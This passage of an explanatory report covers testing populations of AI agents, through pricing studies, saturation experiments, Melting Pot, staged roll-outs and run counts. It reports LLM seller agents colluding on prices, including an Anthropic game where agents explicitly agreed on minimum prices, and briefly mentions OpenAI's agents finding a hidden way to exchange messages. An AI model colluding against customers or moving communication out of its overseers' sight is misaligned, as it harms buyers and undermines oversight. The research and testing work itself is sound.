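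Results for shared resources are less encouraging. Mori and Johnson had three or four agents compete for one or two units of a resource. Groups of larger models requested more than was available in 72.5 per cent of rounds, and groups of smaller ones in 53.8 per cent. Four agents competing for two units would overload the system in only 31 per cent of rounds if each decided by coin flip. But the groups differed in size, capacity and instructions, so the gap between larger and smaller models may have other causes. Some overloads may also reflect a tendency to request the resource more than correlation between the agents' choices. Groups of three agents told to be optimistic overloaded a single unit in 89 per cent of rounds, against 25 per cent for those told to be cautious.

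When the message in the road game included the warning, letting GPT-5.4 mini reason before choosing cut the average trip from about 92 minutes to between 70 and 75. The newer GPT-6 Luna did worse with reasoning than without it. At its default reasoning setting, its copies crowded onto one road even when the message contained no warning, and the average trip took 92 minutes.

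## Pricing algorithms: one adopter or a whole market

Unlike agents that lose time by all choosing the same road, sellers that all choose the same high price make money at their customers' expense. There is also evidence on pricing that the other cases lack, from a real market where one seller used a pricing algorithm in some towns and every seller used one in others.

### Petrol stations in Germany

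Pricing software based on machine learning became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. The stations have to disclose their prices, so researchers have detailed records. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used these records to estimate how the software affected stations' margins, the difference between what they charge for fuel and what they pay for it.

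Stations without a local competitor did not increase their margins after adopting pricing algorithms. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted, so a trial at just one station would not have revealed the increase. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the four researchers, put that increase at almost 40 per cent in a summary article. For example, if two rival stations each had a margin of 10 cents a litre, their margins would stay near 10 cents after one adopted and reach almost 14 cents after both did.

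The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. A 2020 draft by Assad and the same colleagues reported a rise of 28 per cent when both stations in a pair adopted, and no change when only one did. In a talk summarised by MSI (2024), Ershov reported a rise of 30 per cent for markets of two or three stations.

Clark and Ershov point to a change in behaviour as the reason margins rose. Where every station had adopted algorithmic pricing, a station became more likely to cut its price immediately after a rival did, but no more likely to follow a rival's increase. A price cut therefore attracted extra customers for less time. Better demand forecasts could also raise margins, but they should help a station without competitors too.

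### Which stations had adopted

No public record shows which stations bought the software, so the researchers looked for sudden changes in four habits:

- how many times a day the station changed its price
- how quickly it responded to competitors
- how strongly it reacted to the price of crude oil
- how strongly it reacted to local weather

For each habit, they found the week when a station's behaviour changed most clearly. They counted the station as an adopter if at least two of these weeks fell within a four-week period. About 20 per cent of stations qualified. Most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, when, judging by the vendors' promotional material, the software became widely available.

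Some of these coincidences could be chance. If each station's four weeks fell at random over three years, about 27 per cent of stations would have two of them within four weeks of each other. Counting only large changes would lower that figure, but the concentration in one summer is better evidence of adoption than the number of stations. Random mistakes in identifying adopters would tend to shrink the measured difference between partial and full adoption, so they can't easily explain why only full adoption raised margins.

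Mistakes that affect neighbouring stations together are more worrying. A new road or a change in local demand could alter the pricing habits and margins of every station in a town at once, and the researchers would wrongly classify them all as adopters. To reduce this risk, they predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, since a brand's headquarters may help pay for the software. This works only if the brand did not change something else that affected margins at the same time.

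A station without the software might also start changing its prices more often because a rival with the software does, so the researchers could count two adopters where there was one. They don't know whether neighbouring adopters used the same program, so a market with full adoption may not be a homogeneous population.

### How a price can stay high without an agreement

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) showed in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* that simulated sellers can learn to keep prices high without communicating. They used Q-learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. The program keeps a table with an entry for each price it could charge after each recent set of prices. The entry estimates the total future profit from that choice, and the program updates it after every round:

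new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × best estimate for the next round)

The learning rate α sets how quickly new results replace old ones, and δ is the weight on the next round's profit compared with this round's. Each estimate includes the best estimate for the following round, so later losses gradually lower the estimated value of the choice that led to them.

*Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (Werner, 2025) uses a simple market in which sixty customers each buy one unit from the cheapest seller, as long as the price is no more than 4. Sellers have no costs, charge whole-number prices and split the customers if they tie for the lowest price. The competitive price is 1 and the most profitable joint price is 4.

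Suppose sellers A and B both charge 4, and A cuts its price to 3. B responds by dropping to 1, A does the same, and they then raise their prices together.

| Round | A's price | B's price | A's profit | A's profit without the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 180 | 120 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 30 | 120 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 60 | 120 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 90 | 120 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 120 | 120 |

The cut earns A an extra 60 in the first round but costs it 180 over the next three. With Werner's δ of 0.95, charging 4 forever is worth 120/(1 − 0.95), or 2,400, while cutting the price once is worth about 2,295. A program whose table contains these values will keep charging 4, even without instructions to cooperate or information that B is a program.

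The prices in this example are invented, but Calvano and colleagues found strategies of the same general form, with a limited period of punishment and then a gradual return to high prices. They report that the result also held when they changed the number of sellers or gave them different costs.

The result depends on how the other seller responds. If B never reacted, A would earn 180 in every round by undercutting it. But if B dropped to 1 halfway through the first round and A matched it at once, A would earn 90 + 15 = 105 in that round, so undercutting B would lose money immediately. This may be why quick responses matter at petrol stations.

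Economists disagree about whether such programs learn to punish price cuts. Lee (2026) notes in *Who Leads and Who Collects* that some researchers attribute the high prices to programs that stop experimenting too soon. Those programs might start to undercut each other if they experimented more, whereas the threat of punishment would discourage undercutting.

The price in the example recovers within four rounds, so the harm is a steady bad outcome rather than an instability. The petrol station case is direct evidence that the effect of one adopter may not predict the effect of many, but it doesn't show that markets have hidden instabilities like the one in a platoon.

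### Language models as sellers

Q-learning programs need long training, and competitors can exploit them. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested agents that need no special training. They first gave GPT-4 a market with no competitors, and in all three runs it found a nearly optimal price within 100 rounds. They chose GPT-4 for their main experiment because it did well in this test.

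The researchers then had two GPT-4 agents compete for 300 rounds. Each agent saw past prices and its own sales, and wrote notes for its next turn. The researchers told the agents to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning cooperation or that the competitor was a program. They ran the experiment 21 times with each of two prompts. The cautious prompt told agents not to undermine profitability, while the undercutting prompt told them that a price below the competitor's usually sells more.

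Prices ended above the competitive level of 1.47 with both prompts. They averaged 1.69 with the undercutting prompt. The cautious prompt led to higher prices and near-monopoly profits. A monopolist controlling both sellers would have charged 1.92.

Trying to avoid a price war was part of the reason. When the researchers replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, its next price rose by about 0.04 on average. A sentence about undercutting lowered it by about the same amount. Asking the model about its intentions would not have revealed the problem, because ChatGPT said it wouldn't help a seller collude.

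Fish and colleagues also paired agents with different prompts. Prices were still above the competitive level, but the agent with the cautious prompt charged less than it did against a copy of itself. A test against a seller with a different prompt would therefore have underestimated its prices in a market of copies. In February 2026 they repeated the experiment with two copies of the newer GPT-5.2, both given the cautious prompt. The average price was 1.79, about 70 per cent of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price.

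Anthropic ran a pricing game in which three to eight agents paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One told the others that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". When they could not communicate directly, they used a public list of prices to match each other to the penny.

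The explicit agreement is clear evidence of collusion. Matching prices alone are weaker evidence, because identical sellers that compete hard can also charge the same price, close to cost. Anthropic describes the matching as collusion but doesn't publish the prices or say whether the results changed between three agents and eight.

### People and algorithms in the same market

In laboratory markets, researchers can control how many sellers use an algorithm. Werner trained Q-learning programs against each other, stopped their learning and then had them compete with people. In markets with two sellers, a program and a person charged about as much as two people did, while two programs charged more. The German petrol stations showed the same pattern.

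Markets with three sellers could mislead a tester more. A market with one program and two people was more competitive than one with three people. With more programs, prices could rise again, even above those in the all-human market, especially when the people were inexperienced. A regulator who watched only the first adopter would see prices fall and might expect more adoption to lower them further.

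Normann and Sternberg (2021), in *Human-Algorithm Interaction*, found that a single adopter had the opposite effect. Three sellers each chose between a high and a low price. Each earned 800 if all three charged the high price and 480 if all three charged the low price. If only one charged the low price, it earned 1,440 and the other two earned nothing.

In some of these markets, a simple program set one seller's price. It charged the high price in the first round, and then charged it with a probability equal to the share of its rivals that had charged it in the previous round. Prices were significantly higher than in markets with three people, whether or not the people knew a program was present. An earlier version of the study, *Hybrid collusion*, found no significant difference in markets with four sellers.

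The seller that used the program earned significantly less than its rivals, even though the higher prices raised profits across the market. A seller that compared its profit with its rivals' might have abandoned the program, while customers were paying more because of it.

In Werner's study, the program learned its strategy by competing with other programs, whereas Normann and Sternberg chose a rule that starts by cooperating and rewards cooperation. A single adopter can therefore raise or lower prices, depending on which program it uses.

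Normann and Sternberg did not test a market made up only of copies, but we can work out from their rule what would happen. Three copies would start with the high price and keep it indefinitely. If one charged the low price for a single round by mistake, each of the others would then have a 50 per cent chance of doing the same. The market would eventually return to the high price for good two times in three, and otherwise fall to the low price for good. A market of copies could therefore be both more expensive and more fragile than the mixed market.

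### Mixing different models

Competing businesses may buy software built on different models, which might make collusion harder. Lee tested this with four sellers, using the cheapest available Gemini, Claude, GPT and DeepSeek models. Each combination of models played 20 games of 200 rounds. The collusion index in the table is 0 when profits are at the competitive level and 1 when they are at the monopoly level. A game counted as settled if prices had almost stopped changing by the last 50 rounds.

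| Four sellers | Collusion index | Games that settled, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| All Gemini | 0.72 | 19 |
| All Claude | 0.79 | 19 |
| All DeepSeek | 0.24 | 14 |
| All GPT | −0.15 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 16 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 5 |

Across all combinations, mixed markets were not significantly more competitive than markets of copies of one model. Markets that mixed Gemini and Claude were more collusive than markets of copies of either model. Gemini always started at 3.00, well above the monopoly price of 2.05, and Claude started at 2.50. Both lowered their prices over about the first 30 rounds and then almost stopped responding to price cuts, so markets with two Gemini sellers tended to settle at a high price. DeepSeek sellers exploited this by charging a few cents less than Gemini, and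 they earned more.

The market with one of each model was much more competitive than the average market of copies of a single model, and this difference appeared in both of Lee's batches of games. The other differences between mixed and single-model markets are less certain, because none remained statistically significant after Lee corrected for the number of comparisons. Lee also turned the models' reasoning off or to its lowest setting, so stronger models might behave differently.

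In most games among copies of GPT, prices drifted above the monopoly level instead of holding steady, and so many customers stopped buying that profits fell. Lee did not measure whether small price changes grew, so this may not be an instability in the strict sense. A mixed test could still have revealed the problem, because prices settled in only 6 of 60 games when two GPT sellers competed with two sellers using another model. In traffic, other drivers can hide one amplifying car by damping the wave, but here the other sellers reacted to GPT's price changes and prices kept moving across the market.

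## Tests that vary the number and share of agents

Some faults in the pricing experiments appeared only when every seller used an algorithm, while others also appeared in mixed markets. A tester therefore needs results for several group sizes and several shares of agents. Running all these tests can be expensive, so it makes sense to check first whether a calculation could replace them.

### Calculating the group from one agent

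A tester can measure one agent's response function and use it to predict what a group of copies would do. The two-car prediction for cruise control and the table of choices for the naming game both used this method. It takes few resources because the tester only has to run one or two agents at a time.

*Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety* recommends a broader version, in which researchers measure the relevant properties of an agent, both alone and in interaction, and then establish how those properties influence a group. It argues that toy experiments with current models, such as the prisoner's dilemma, cannot provide robust evidence about how advanced agents will behave in real settings. A measured property might carry over to new settings better than a score from one game. But finding out how a property such as readiness to follow a majority affects a group still usually requires experiments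 with groups.

The calculation works only if the connections between agents are simple and known, as in a line of cars where each follows the one ahead. The agents must also keep responding in the same way throughout the test. A sales agent that learns during the test that its rivals match every price cut will respond differently by the end. The measurements must also cover the situations that the group will create. In the eight-car platoon, the last car slowed to below 25 mph, which was lower than any speed in the two-car tests.

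A tester can check the calculation by using it to predict the results for groups of 5 and 20 agents, then running those groups and comparing. If the prediction is wrong for 20 agents, the tester has no reason to trust the calculation for 1,000.

### Raising the number of copies

If the calculation fails, the tester can run copies of the agent together and keep increasing their number. Repeatedly doubling the group from 2 to 1,024 requires ten group sizes and, if each is run once, 2,046 agents in total. The largest group accounts for about half of them, so stopping at 512 would roughly halve the total.

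Reid and colleagues recommend starting in a sandbox (an isolated test environment) with few agents and few permitted actions, then adding complexity as confidence in the controls grows. They also suggest injecting faults, such as a missing agent, a corrupted message or a delayed reply, and measuring whether the system contains the fault, amplifies it or recovers. This is like making the lead car brake. Without a fault, a group may run smoothly through the whole test because it had nothing to amplify.

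The tester also has to decide what happens to shared resources as the group grows. Suppose the number of drivers using the parking app doubles. If the car park doubles in size too, the test isolates how drivers affect one another's choices. If it stays at 50 spaces, the test also measures the effect of crowding. Both versions are useful, but the tester needs to record which one was run to interpret the result.

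A sweep of group sizes can stop too soon. In the naming game, some groups needed about 10,000 agents before they always reached the same agreement. Large groups are even harder to test on realistic tasks, because the number of possible states multiplies with each added agent. Reid and colleagues say that existing tests therefore use simplified simulations, which leaves a wide gap between what developers evaluate and what happens in deployment. A sweep that includes only groups of identical agents also gives no information about mixed groups.

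### Assigning the share at random

To measure the effect of the share of a group that is treated, economists can randomly assign a share to each of many separate groups, then randomly choose which members of each group to treat. Baird, Bohren and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Design of Experiments in the Presence of Interference*, call this a randomised saturation design, where saturation means the share treated.

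Suppose a courier firm with 50 depots of 20 vans each wants to test an agent that plans routes. The agent reserves loading bays for longer than it needs, which helps its own van but delays all the others. To vary the share of vans that use the agent, the firm assigns each share to ten depots at random and records the percentage of deliveries that arrive on time.

| Share of vans with the agent | Vans with the agent | Other vans | Whole depot |
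|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 50 | 50 |
| 25% | 55 | 45 | 47.5 |
| 50% | 50 | 40 | 45 |
| 75% | 45 | 35 | 42.5 |
| 100% | 40 | – | 40 |

In every mixed depot, the on-time rate is 10 percentage points higher for vans with the agent than for vans without it. A manager who compared vans within only one depot would give the agent to every van, and on-time deliveries would fall from 50 to 40 per cent. Comparing depots with different shares of vans using the agent reveals this decline.

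Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, used this design to study a French programme for unemployed graduates under 30. Private agencies gave each participant a dedicated caseworker and earned most of their fee only if the participant found a lasting job. The researchers sorted 235 local job markets into 47 sets of five similar areas. Within each set, they randomly chose which area would have 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of its eligible job-seekers assigned to the programme.

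Eight months later, among people unemployed at the start, those offered help were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a stable job than people in the same areas who were not offered it. But those without an offer were 2.1 points less likely to have a stable job than job-seekers in areas without the programme. The net gain for those offered help was therefore only about 0.4 points. J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomised evaluations, points out that without the comparison between areas, the programme would have appeared to work in the short run. Even the 2.5-point advantage had disappeared after a year.

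The evidence that some job-seekers displaced others is suggestive but not strong. The 2.1-point loss was significant only at the 10 per cent level, and the researchers could not tell whether it grew with the share of eligible graduates offered help. One reason is that eligible graduates made up on average only 19 per cent of young job-seekers, so raising the share from 25 to 75 per cent extended the offer to only another 9.5 per cent of young job-seekers. Only about a third of those offered help enrolled. A test of AI agents could also vary the share widely within a small group and barely change it in the whole population. If a firm runs a tenth of a city's vans, putting the agent in all of them raises its share of the city's vans to only 10 per cent.

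Spreading depots across several shares also makes comparisons between shares less precise. Suppose on-time rates differ between otherwise identical depots with a standard deviation of 5 points. With ten depots at each share, the difference between two shares has a standard error of about 2.2 points. The 10-point fall from no agents to all agents would be clear, but the 2.5-point fall at a share of 25 per cent would not. If the firm used only the two extremes, with 25 depots at each, the standard error would drop to 1.4 points, but the firm would learn nothing about the shares in between. Baird and colleagues prove a general version of this trade-off, in which designs that reveal more about the effect of the share measure the average effect of treatment less precisely.

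The right design depends on the question. *Experimentation for homogeneous policy change* (2021) proposes designs for estimating what happens when everyone is under the same policy, as in the comparison between F(0) and F(1). *Optimizing Randomized and Deterministic Saturation Designs under Interference* (Cai, Pouget-Abadie and Airoldi, 2022) shows that if participants don't affect one another at all, simpler designs are optimal and there is no need to vary the share.

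All of these designs assume that the groups don't affect each other. The French researchers thought this assumption was reasonable because only 17 per cent of the eligible young people who found work had to move for it. Software agents can break it more easily, since two groups in separate simulations may slow each other down by calling the same online service, or may find a hidden way to exchange messages, as OpenAI's agents did.

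### Visitors, residents and copies

Melting Pot, a set of tests from DeepMind, scores the same agents both as a minority and as a majority of the population. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) explain why in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, using the example of a self-driving car maker that doesn't know whether its cars will be rare or will soon make up most of the traffic.

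The tests take place in small game worlds. In one, players harvest apples that stop growing back if anyone picks a patch bare. Researchers can train their agents in the same world as much as they like, but the agents meet the other players, called the background population, only in the test. There are three modes:

- In **visitor** mode, the tested agents are a minority and may have to fit in with the habits of the others.
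- In **resident** mode, they are the majority, and the question is whether their cooperation survives a few strangers.
- In **universalisation** mode, copies of one agent fill every place.

Universalisation mode is the strictest test of a homogeneous population. It picks one agent from the trained group and copies it, whereas resident mode picks each agent separately, so the agents may differ. Trained agents that share out the work could do well together even though copies of any one of them would fail.

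The main score is the average reward of the tested agents, leaving out the background players. The courier firm's agent would score 59 when one van in 20 uses it, 45 when 75 per cent do and 40 when all do. The score would show this decline but not the harm to the other vans. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) suggests also measuring the average reward of the background players and how unequally they share it, since harm to them may indicate what the agents would do to people.

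Leibo and colleagues found that agents trained to maximise the whole group's reward often coped worse with unfamiliar partners than agents trained to maximise their own reward. An agent that behaves well among familiar partners may therefore behave badly in a mixed group, just as one that behaves well in a mixed group may behave badly among copies of itself.

The suite grew from more than 80 test scenarios in 2021 to more than 250 in 2022, but each group is small. The original games had between 2 and 16 players, and most had about eight. If each participant amplified a disturbance by 5 per cent, the growth would be obvious along a chain of 50, but a chain of eight would enlarge the disturbance by less than half. The background players are also trained programs, so doing well as a visitor doesn't show that an agent would get on well with people.

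Five of the Melting Pot researchers have since worked on similar tests for LLM agents. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest for such agents in situations where the participants' interests partly conflict. The next step may be to check whether any of these scores predict behaviour outside the test. Hammond and colleagues call for studies of how well multi-agent tests and simulations match real deployments.

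### Rolling out in stages

The most realistic test is to deploy the agent to a small share of users and increase the share gradually. This needs no simulated people, but failures harm real people, so the tester has to notice trouble before it becomes serious.

The time a group takes to recover from a small disturbance is a better warning of instability than average performance, which may give none. For example, the share of a disturbance left after each round might rise steadily from 50 per cent when there are no agents to 110 per cent when everyone is an agent.

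| Share of agents | Disturbance left after one round | Rounds until less than a tenth is left |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 4 |
| 25% | 65% | 6 |
| 50% | 80% | 11 |
| 75% | 95% | 45 |
| 100% | 110% | Never, because it grows |

At a share of 50 per cent the group is still stable and its average results might look normal, but it already takes almost three times as long to recover as it did without agents. A tester who had measured 50, 65 and 80 per cent at the first three stages could extend the line and predict that disturbances will start to grow at a share of about 83 per cent. The prediction depends on the line staying straight, so it is a reason to pause and investigate rather than a safe limit.

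Some failures give no such warning. German petrol margins rose only with full adoption, and Waymo's cars had coped with smaller power cuts. A gradual roll-out can also mislead because the season or competitors' behaviour may change between stages, which may look like an effect of the agents' share. A company that operates in many cities can reduce this problem by choosing at random which cities move to the next stage first.

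Updates need the same treatment as new agents. If a company spends a year raising an agent's share to 80 per cent and then updates every copy overnight, the new version's share jumps from zero to 80 per cent.

A roll-out also needs a way to slow or stop the agents. Reid and colleagues describe a market where shopping agents all switch to the cheapest supplier, which then raises its price, so they all move to the next one. The researchers suggest a compulsory delay before each transaction takes effect, and automatic pauses when too many agents switch at once. The operator of the marketplace would have to run these controls, because no company can see what the other companies' agents are doing.

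### How many runs are enough

The reruns of *MANGO Arena* showed that a group of LLM agents can behave very differently in two runs of the same test. Even a large group needs more than one run. A run with 1,000 copies contains thousands of decisions, but the copies affect one another, so it provides only one result for the group.

Averages can hide the results that matter most. Suppose a supply chain managed by people always costs 100, while one managed by agents costs 80 in 98 per cent of runs and 900 in the other 2 per cent. The agents' average is 96.4, so they look slightly better, even though one run in 50 might bankrupt the firm. A tester who did 30 runs would have a 55 per cent chance of seeing no bad ones and, if so, would report an average of 80.

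The number of runs should depend on how rare a failure the tester needs to detect. If a failure happens in a fraction q of runs, the chance of missing it in n independent runs is (1 − q)ⁿ. A 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once requires about 3/q runs.

| How often the failure happens | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|
| 1 run in 10 | 29 |
| 1 run in 20 | 59 |
| 1 run in 100 | 299 |
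| 1 run in 1,000 | 2,995 |

By the same rule, thirty runs without a failure are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 10 per cent. Agapiou and colleagues trained each type of agent three times in each game world. If a training method produced a badly behaved group one time in ten, three attempts would produce none 73 per cent of the time.

To compare the average results of two versions of an agent, a tester needs about 16(s/d)² runs of each version, where s is the standard deviation between runs and d is the difference the tester wants to detect. This gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of d at the usual 5 per cent significance level. For the supply chain run by Qwen-3 4B, where the standard deviation was 26 per cent of the average cost, detecting a 10 per cent change in cost would take about 108 runs of each version. For Llama 4 Maverick, where the standard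 deviation was 52 per cent, it would take about 433. A tester can estimate s from a small pilot before deciding how many runs to do.

Testers can save most of this effort by creating the rare event deliberately, though this works only for triggers they have thought of. Suppose a power cut happens on one day in 1,000, and a fleet of agents fails in a fifth of power cuts. A tester who simulated power cuts at that rate would need about 15,000 days to be reasonably sure of seeing the failure. If every simulated day included a power cut, 14 days would be enough.

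### Objections to testing whole populations

A large developer could easily afford to test full populations in a simple game, but not on tasks in which each agent works for hours. For a 95% chance of seeing a failure that happens in one run in 100, a tester needs 299 runs. With 100 copies making 50 decisions each, that is about 1.5 million calls to the model, which would cost $15,000 at one cent a call. It therefore makes sense to start with calculations and small groups, which can eliminate many bad designs, and to test only the agents that pass in the largest groups.

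Simulated people may not behave like real ones, which is a serious problem for tests of mixed groups. In the traffic calculations, a small change in the assumed human gain was enough to change whether a mixed platoon damped or amplified a wave. Testers can check whether their conclusion changes when they use several models of people, or they can recruit real people for small groups, as Ezaki and colleagues did in the road game. A group made up entirely of copies has no people to simulate, so the setting that developers test least is in this respect the easiest to build.

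The objection that nobody knows the future mix of agents is harder to answer. Reid and colleagues suggest that a company build a range of plausible counterparties, including other instances of its own agent, and test against all of them. They accept that this is less valid than testing with the real counterparties, because it depends on the company's assumptions about how others have built their agents. Testing only the two extremes is not enough, because results at intermediate shares may not lie between those at the extremes, as Werner's markets with three sellers showed. A developer can still report the range of shares over which an agent performed acceptably, and the operator can then monitor whether the share leaves that range.

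### What official and expert documents ask for

Experts from AI companies, governments and universities met in Singapore in May 2026 and produced ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents. One is multi-agent stability, meaning that a system can withstand failures that arise from interactions between agents. Under this principle, organisations that deploy agents should test for behaviour that emerges from these interactions, even if each agent has passed its own evaluation. Developers should consider how errors accumulate and how shared components could make agents fail together. Tests should also span deployments that share models, tools or infrastructure, which would cover copies of one model at different companies. The principle does not specify how many agents to test, what share of the population they should make up or what counts as a pass, so an organisation could claim to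 follow it after a single test with four agents.

Reid and colleagues' framework for the Australian government is more specific about who should test what. An organisation that controls all the agents should assemble them as it plans to deploy them and run them over many rounds. When several organisations share a system, none of them can test all of it alone, so the framework suggests that their agreement require joint tests and provide a shared sandbox. These controls are not legal requirements, and Reid and colleagues say the field still needs standards for evaluating multi-agent systems.

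Regulators could write a test most easily for cars, because string stability has an exact definition. In 2021, Ciuffo and colleagues proposed that regulators require it of adaptive cruise control and any future automated driving system. Manufacturers could meet the requirement with longer time gaps, faster responses or systems that react to several vehicles ahead. One obstacle Ciuffo and colleagues saw was that international safety rules did not cover cruise control, because regulators treated it as a comfort feature under the driver's responsibility. The other was the difficulty of verifying that a car is string stable in all driving conditions.

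The first United Nations regulation for approving automated vehicles, adopted in 2020, included no requirement or test for string stability. It covered systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways at up to 60 km/h, and it set safety tests and minimum time gaps. According to Ciuffo and colleagues, those gaps were close to the ones they had measured in the cars they tested, so the minimums did not guarantee stability. A UN working group had by then listed a broader aim, that automated vehicles should not disrupt the normal flow of traffic, but had not yet turned it into a test. It is unclear whether any vehicle rule adopted since 2021 requires string stability.
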